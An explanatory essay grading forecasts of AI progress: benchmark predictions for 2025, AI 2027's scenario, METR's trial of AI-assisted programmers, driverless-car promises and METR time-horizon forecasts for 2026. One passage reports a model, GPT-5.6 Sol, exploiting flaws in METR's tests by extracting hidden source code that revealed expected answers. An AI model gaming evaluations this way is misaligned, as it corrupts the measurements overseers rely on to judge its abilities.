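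In five questions, respondents predicted the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld has more than 350 everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

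| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain divided by expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They were too low for Cybench and OSWorld and too high for SWE-bench Verified, so no single adjustment would have improved all five.

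The RE-Bench result is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

### How well the ranges did

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each answer, and between a third and two-fifths did:

| Question | Valid intervals | Share that contained the result |
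|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from calibrated forecasters. This makes the survey the best available evidence that a crowd can be roughly calibrated on AI benchmarks.

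The 684 intervals cover only five questions, and every interval on a question is scored against the same result, so they provide at most five independent tests. If Cybench had ended the year at 62%, many more of the intervals would have contained the result, and the respondents would have looked better without knowing anything more. The results are probably correlated across questions too. With a correlation of 0.7, the five questions would count as only about 1.3 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, since SWE-bench Verified fell short of forecasts while Cybench exceeded them.

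The coverage figure for OSWorld may also be too high. Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, but its discussion of the ranges still uses the old score. If the coverage figure is also based on the old score, the true coverage is probably lower, because the corrected score is further from the median forecast.

### Did the respondents just happen to be optimists?

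People who expect fast progress will look well calibrated in a year of fast progress, whether or not they understand its causes. AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than many other forecasters, predicting that AI would reach 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. More than six months later, Todd, who had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was still more than most forecasters expected. If AI Digest had put its questions to a panel like LEAP, the results would probably have looked like another case of experts expecting too little.

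Some evidence suggests that optimism alone doesn't explain the good forecasts. If it did, the most optimistic respondents should have done best, but those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. However, most of the second group still expected human-level AI by 2040, so this only compares optimists with slightly less extreme optimists.

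The errors also went in both directions. The group overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about AI, and badly underestimated revenue. Guessing high on every question would not have produced that pattern.

### Cybench, SWE-bench and OSWorld

On Cybench, the survey gave respondents a starting score of 35%, achieved by one of Anthropic's models. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the organisers didn't know about it. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have put the forecast at 72% and halved the miss from 20 points to 10.

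The rationales help to explain the rest. Epoch AI read the few dozen that people gave and found two common reasons for low forecasts. Some respondents wrote that the tasks were hard, but didn't extend the existing trend or explain how they chose their number. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 tasks and reported that it solved 32.

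The belief about scrutiny was unrelated to how fast AI was learning to hack. These respondents had considered a real influence on published scores but overestimated it, so their error was a wrong parameter. Their ranges were not especially narrow, since 70% of the ranges still contained a result 20 points above the median.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, respondents' forecasts were too high. They argued that its coding tasks suited models trained to reason, that companies worked hard to raise their scores on it, and that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%. Together, the models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems at least once.

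One likely cause is another bad starting figure. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had scored about 72%, and some respondents reasoned from there. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score, because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The record under the survey's rules was 62%. A gain of 16 points from 72% gives 88%, but the same gain from 62% gives 78%, a little below the actual result. The rationales don't show how many people started from 72%, so this may account for only part of the miss. AI 2027 also forecast too high a score on this benchmark.

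Forecasters disagreed about what OSWorld required. Those with high forecasts saw it as a set of engineering problems that more work would solve, while those with low forecasts thought it depended on understanding images of a screen, which language models were bad at. The second group had misunderstood the benchmark, because a model can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, but few people knew this at the time. The score is also hard to compare with earlier ones, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web.

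### FrontierMath before and after o3

The median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined answers from two groups whose medians were both wrong. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median was roughly 10% among people who answered before the announcement, about 30 points too low, and roughly 50% among those who answered afterwards, about 10 points too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* puts 138 people on the leaderboard in the earlier group and 275 in the later one. A different mix of the two groups could have made the overall median anything from far too low to somewhat too high.

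AI systems had already beaten the early respondents' median by the end of 2024, a year before the question closed. These respondents were in a similar position to the tournament forecasters who answered just before Minerva's result on MATH. Timing also affected the rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall but eighth among those who had answered before o3. Cotra, however, came third despite answering on 13 December, about a week before o3 was announced.

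According to Epoch AI, respondents updated slightly too far after o3. Before o3, they expected a gain of about 8 points over the following year. Afterwards, they expected about 26 points on top of o3's 24%. They treated the jump both as a new starting score and as a sign that scores would now rise faster. Both conclusions were right, but scores rose only about 17 more points.

Part of that overshoot came from a mismatch in measurements. The starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was about 18.7%. Adding the forecast gain of 26 points to that score gives 45%, so the mismatch may explain about half of the 10-point error.

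Forecasters' error shrank from 30 points to 10, so this doesn't show that they should have reacted much less. The two groups also contained different people, so the comparison can't show how far any one person changed their mind. If the later group's forecasts were too early, they were not early by much, since Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

Epoch AI's own analyst was further off. In May 2025 the analyst expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve nearly all of these would score about 75%. But AI systems don't solve problems in the order people find them difficult. They can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem with an informal argument, and they still fail on some easier ones. The error was structural,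 because the analyst wrongly assumed that scores depended on how difficult people find the problems.

### The risk-level questions

OpenAI rates its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. The survey asked whether any model would reach a higher level than the one OpenAI had given o1-preview, its leading model in autumn 2024:

| Area | Change asked about | Median probability | Result |
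|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The Brier score for the three that resolved is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from the weapons question.

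A model could reach the high level for weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that AI was unlikely to come up with anything truly new, which seems to have been correct but ruled out only the first route. They also doubted that AI could give non-experts much help. This turned out to be the mistake, as Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the second condition. Because these respondents had considered the second route but set its probability too low, their error was a wrong parameter. Anyone who considered only the first route made a structural error.

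The result also needed some interpretation because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. The next month, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous, though they had already resolved the cybersecurity and autonomy questions as yes. A forecast of 30% was too low, but one question whose outcome was in doubt for months is weak evidence that forecasters generally failed to foresee biological risks.

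### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much.

The survey's starting figures added up to $4.7 billion, but the one for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The miss can therefore be split into an error in the starting figure and an error in growth:

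30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) = 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.9.

Here 4.75 is the multiple by which revenue actually grew during 2025, and 3.4 is the multiple implied by the median forecast. The two errors are almost the same size, so each explains about half of the miss. This split is approximate because it uses medians and assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they were given and would have applied the same multiple to a better one. Many rationales did mention growth of two to three times a year. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

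The extra growth came mostly from the smaller companies. OpenAI reached about $20 billion, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, up from $5.5 billion. It grew by a factor of 3.6, close to what respondents had implied for all three companies. Anthropic and xAI together made up the remaining $10 billion or so, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. A forecaster who applied one growth rate to the total would have missed this, because a small company can grow much faster than a large one.

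Respondents also overlooked OpenAI's projection, mentioned in the question, that it would take in $11.6 billion over the whole of 2025. To meet that projection, its annualised revenue would have had to grow steadily by about 11% a month, from $3.6 billion in August 2024 to roughly $19 billion by December 2025. That is more for OpenAI alone than the median forecast for all three companies combined. Respondents had reason to distrust a company's projection of its own sales, but their intervals should have allowed for it, and only 57.7% of them contained the result. Overconfidence therefore made this miss worse, although more of the intervals would probably have contained the result if the starting figure had been correct.

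Some forecasters may have misread "annualised" as the total for the year. Of the 33 rationales, nine clearly used annualised revenue, two clearly used the yearly total, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. Cotra, who forecast about $17 billion, admits on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question. The companies' total revenue for 2025 was close to $17 billion, but she thinks she reached her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure, in which case the misreading made no difference to her forecast.

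Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, and the result was about 0.6%. The few who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to draw public attention. Others seem to have picked a small round number. Choosing 2% instead of 1% doubles the forecast, so the miss is weak evidence of how respondents thought opinion would change.

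### Early signs from the 2026 survey

The organisers ran a new edition of the survey that closed on 25 January 2026. AI Digest's home page, *Interactive AI explainers*, listed no interim results in late November, but some evidence on the same subjects is already available.

One survey question concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale. The highest score was 154 when Cotra forecast 169 for the end of 2026. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* used the same question. In March, its traders put the chance of a score of 170 or more at about 62%, so they expected slightly more progress than Cotra had. In *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), Cotra judged that AI was mastering new tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

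Cotra's median forecast for revenue was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion by July, so her median will probably prove too low, though the result may well fall within her range. Her median implied that revenue would grow 3.6-fold over the year, slightly more than the forecast that had proved too low in 2025. This time, however, her 80th percentile allowed for nearly tenfold growth.

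## Forecasts that expected too much of AI

Some of the people behind the AI Digest survey also wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of very fast AI progress. Published in April 2025, it describes how a fictional leading company might automate its own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues included many numerical predictions so that readers could check the scenario, and in early 2026 they graded those whose dates had passed.

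### What AI 2027 got wrong about 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means progress as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It puts the combined pace on quantitative measures at roughly 0.65.

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
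| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon for coding | Central path of the authors' model | 1.04 times the expected pace |
| AI's speed-up of AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Far behind |
| Largest training run | Growing | Probably none larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

The 0.65 figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives between 0.58 and 0.66, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew about as expected.

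Several of the shortfalls came from bad starting figures. The scenario started SWE-bench Verified at 72%, apparently the same o3 score that misled some of AI Digest's respondents. Measured from the survey's starting record of 62%, the rise to 74.5% was 12.5 points, almost the 13 the scenario predicted.

The figure for AI's speed-up of research, or uplift, had the same problem. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, writing as one of the authors, explained that its very low score of 17% mostly reflected a revised estimate of how large uplift was, not how much it had grown. Suppose forecasters think AI speeds up research by 30% and predict 50% a year later. They then learn that the true figure was 10% at the start and is 30% now. Uplift has risen by the 20 points they predicted, but only to the level where they thought it began, so they score its progress as zero.

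The authors had also drawn one curve wrongly on the graph they shared. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. But the authors expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they now put the lead at two months at most.

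In August 2026 they regraded the scenario and put actual progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. Part of the increase came from removing older predictions, including the poor benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. By then the scenario's largest error was overestimating public concern about AI, as AI Digest's respondents had also done.

### Was the scenario overconfident?

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their medians were later because AGI could arrive decades after that year but only a couple of years before it. A forecaster with such a lopsided distribution should expect events to run slower than the most likely path more than half the time.

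AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists two authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
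| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The middle of 2027 is 27 months after April 2025, and the middle of 2028 is 39 months after it. Kokotajlo's own median therefore implied that events would move at about 27/39, or 69%, of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's implied 27/75, or 36%. The calculation is rough because it assumes a steady pace, but it suggests that a result of 65% was close to what Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected.

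Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that *AI 2027*'s authors tried to get the most important points right, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Readers could easily miss this, and several newspapers reported that the authors were confident in the 2027 date. The authors concede that they did not report their median forecasts very prominently.

A vivid scenario with an early date attracts more attention than a probability distribution, which may have influenced how the forecast was presented. But the wish for attention is a poor explanation for the date, since Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 since late 2022, before there was a scenario to promote.

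### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo first moved his mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. Lifland attributed his July change to corrections to their timelines model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He moved his date again in November, based on a new version of the model.

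In 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The automated coder milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, three ways of estimating the date, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar answers, and the authors' forecasts moved slightly earlier.

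The largest change came in November, after METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

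2^0.8 = 1.74.

That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the authors' most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%. All the authors now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, although Lifland's median in January was 2035.

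The evidence for the reversal is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is still 80%, that range implies an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the lower end would have been much less surprising under the forecasting model.

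AI 2027's early shortfalls came mainly from wrong parameters. Its account of the drivers held up fairly well, and its stated medians allowed for slower progress. The later miss was in the opposite direction, because the forecasters' model predicted too little acceleration from AI. They looked for the cause in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

### The trial of experienced programmers

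The evidence of a slowdown that led Lifland to move his date in July 2025 came from a randomised trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

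The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025, though they didn't have to use AI. They completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour.

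The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result. In the last column, the job would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
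| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but every group's forecast was far outside that range. After months of experience, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them time.

Their predicted times for individual jobs correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. AI did not slow them down on the jobs where they had expected it to help most, so they had some idea of where it was useful. Their error was a bias in the overall level of their forecasts, which a wider range would not have corrected.

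### Why good test scores did not save time

Earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for programming tasks by 56% and 21%. The midpoint is 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts predicted. This may be a coincidence, but those experiments were an obvious starting point for a forecast. The experiments used artificial tasks. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. Benchmarks have similar limits, since their problems are usually self-contained and a computer grades the answers.

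In early tests on some of the same projects, Becker and colleagues found that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but typically left out the documentation, tests or formatting that a mature project requires. A benchmark that checked only the core would have counted many of these solutions as successes, but maintainers could not have used them as they were. Programmers in the trial accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to it.

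AI can help with part of a job and still make the whole job slower. In an invented example, AI saves 20 minutes of writing and reading code on a 100-minute job, but writing instructions, waiting and correcting the output take 39 minutes, so the job takes 119 minutes. Someone forecasting from test scores alone would leave out those 39 minutes and expect the job to take 80.

The experts' forecasts therefore most likely missed because their model was wrong. They seem to have assumed that AI's ability would translate directly into time saved, leaving out the time needed to check its work and the programmers' own knowledge of the project. They gave single figures without ranges or published reasons, so it is impossible to measure their overconfidence or rule out that they considered both factors but underestimated them.

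The programmers' optimism may also have contributed to the slowdown. They could choose whether to use AI, so anyone who had known when it would waste time could have avoided using it then.

An incentive to make big promises explains little of this optimism. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, but the economists were just as optimistic. The researchers also paid for accuracy, although the incentive was fairly weak. Most experts could earn up to $50, and giving the machine-learning experts' average answer would still have earned about $20.

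### What METR's later work found

METR, which ran the trial, never thought the result applied to all programmers. A month later, METR (2025) explained that it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more reliable conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

A second experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero effect.

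The true time savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown.

If the 18% estimate is roughly right, the original group's forecast of a 24% saving was less than a year early. That would be a more forgivable mistake than misunderstanding what AI could ever do for them, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

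Even if individual developers now work faster, their teams may not gain as much. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers whose gains persisted into May 2026. Time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents caused by new code all grew several times faster than those gains.

The difficulty of measuring uplift also affects the newer forecasts by AI 2027's authors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use a simple model in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Reaching it would take

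5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months,

or until about May 2028. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift, based on METR's second experiment. With that figure the wait is 44 months, until about April 2030.

The higher estimates rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI Futures Project acknowledges that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that a constant exaggeration would not hide the rapid growth. The two surveys covered different groups and used different averages, so some of the increase may not be real. METR's trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports, though it didn't measure how wrong they are for the much stronger AI of 2026.

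### Driverless cars

Car companies similarly underestimated how far a good demonstration was from a useful product. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced that the company would have a fully driverless car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial service by 2021. Ford committed $1 billion to a start-up called Argo AI to develop the software. Ford never launched the car, and in October 2022 it wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion as Argo closed.

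At an investor event in April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. He expected a software update to let cars that customers already owned drive themselves. Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020. It opened a small one in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee riding in each car.

Driverless taxis do work. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By late 2025 it had about 2,500 cars across several American cities, or 0.25% of the one million Musk had predicted for 2020.

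Rare situations help explain the gap. Suppose a car needs human help once every 10,000 miles. Someone who rides 30 miles a day would go almost a year between those events and might think the technology was ready. A million cars driven that far each day would need help 3,000 times a day.

Safety is also slow to prove. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need about

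3 / 1.2 × 100 million = 250 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take more than 11 years to drive that far. Companies can learn from less serious crashes and simulations, but they can't be sure how well these predict deaths.

Regulation is a weaker explanation for Musk's miss. He said at the time that Tesla would not have approval everywhere, and Arizona was already letting Waymo operate. But regulators can set a company back badly after a single failure. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year. Cost mattered too, because a company that saves a driver's wages still has to pay for sensors, maps, maintenance and staff who help stranded cars.

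Both forecasts probably had the wrong structure, since they treated the last rare failures as a small remaining part of the work. Anyone who considered those failures but expected engineers to fix them quickly had a wrong parameter instead. Musk was also overconfident, because he said he was very confident that something no company had yet done at any scale was less than two years away.

Incentives are a separate explanation, and a stronger one here than in the other two cases. Tesla was selling a "Full Self-Driving" option and sought more than $2 billion from investors within two weeks of the event. Musk had already predicted that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, which did not happen. If a public date is partly a sales pitch, it may reveal little about what the speaker believes. Ford also had reasons to impress investors, but it lost a great deal of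 its own money on the forecast, which suggests its managers largely believed it.

### Do forecasters simply expect too little?

These cases rule out the simplest version of that claim. Expecting more from AI everywhere after the MATH miss would have made the forecasts for programmers and cars worse. The errors fit a narrower pattern, in which people underestimate test scores and overestimate how soon AI will be useful outside tests. Forecasters can also predict test scores well and still misjudge how useful AI will be in practice. The median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, while the experts in METR's trial got even the direction of AI's effect wrong.

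But the narrower pattern has exceptions too. AI companies' revenue depends on people finding AI useful, and forecasters underestimated it by almost half in 2025. Metaculus users expected too much growth in computing power and research papers, neither of which measures usefulness. Practical use may lag mainly where mistakes are serious and someone must check the work, as with mature software and cars, and less where a user can discard a bad answer.

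Whether a forecast seems to have expected too much or too little can also depend on when someone grades it. AI 2027's forecast of the speed-up in AI research looked too fast in February 2026 and too slow by November. These three cases also can't show how often forecasters expect too much of AI, since all three are well known partly for seeming to have done so.

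## Forecasts of METR's time horizon for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete by the end of the year. By early March she thought her prediction was much too low. Later measurements suggest it was closer than she thought in March.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR usually reports an AI system's time horizon at a 50% success rate and measures it in human working time. It describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can grade the results. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks, and records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts every task six times.

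Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off. Suppose a system's 50% horizon is four hours and b is 1. The system then has a 20% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

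A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

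*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To find the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a system usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Version 1.1 of its test, released on 29 January, had about 230 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

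METR has so few long tasks that small choices in the analysis matter more. In February it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR (2026). In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

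Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how such attempts were counted.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a consistent error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore easier to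 grade than a forecast in hours, such as Cotra's.

### Which growth rate to continue

When Cotra made her forecast, the longest published horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that she started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours.

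The rule of thumb came from the whole period since 2019. More recent periods give very different answers for the end of 2026:

| Period | Doubling time | Counting from January 2026 | Counting from Opus 4.5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

The last column corrects for a mistake Cotra noticed afterwards. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so she should have added another month of growth.

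All three rates assume steady exponential growth and anyone could have calculated them in January, but the fastest gives more than three times as many hours as the slowest. Cotra writes that she took the 118-day rate "pretty seriously", but her percentiles imply only about a 16% chance of exceeding the 43 hours it gives. Giving the 118-day rate a quarter of the weight and the 212-day rate the rest would have produced roughly the same chance. She mostly left out the 2025 rate because the rule of thumb was what came to mind.

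She now thinks she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone. That would have worked here, but there was reason for caution, because a rate based on one year depends on a handful of models and can change quickly. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, and by the end of the year it was about 107. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) also recalls reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, which came out that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

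### Combining the three rates

The total-variance formula gives a rough idea of what Cotra's forecast would have looked like if she had given the three rates equal weight. Because horizons grow by multiplication, it is easier to measure uncertainty in doublings than in hours. Cotra's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, and this example puts the same spread around each rate's prediction. The three predictions of 16, 43 and 54 hours have a variance of 0.56 between them, so the total variance is

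0.84² + 0.56 = 1.26,

and the standard deviation is about 1.12 doublings. The median comes out near 34 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 17 and an 80th of about 65.

This is only an illustration, and it may count some uncertainty twice, because Cotra's range presumably already allowed for doubt about the growth rate. The bottom of her range hardly moves, while the median rises by 10 hours and the top by 25. Her forecast mainly needed more weight on fast growth, since widening it equally in both directions would have added slow outcomes that none of the three rates supported.

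### Was the forecast really much too low?

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in early February, had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the slowest of the three rates would have put the horizon at almost seven hours by then, which is inside that interval, so the measurement alone couldn't show that Cotra had chosen the wrong rate.

Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them on all six attempts. AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though these projects had unusually precise specifications. Given this evidence, Cotra found it hard to believe that after ten more months AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours.

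Continuing the 2025 rate from Opus 4.6 gives almost the same number:

12 × 2^(10.8/3.5) = 102 hours,

where 10.8 is the number of months left in the year. But starting from the two ends of METR's interval gives 45 hours and 560 hours. By then, the uncertainty in the starting figure mattered more than the choice between the two faster rates.

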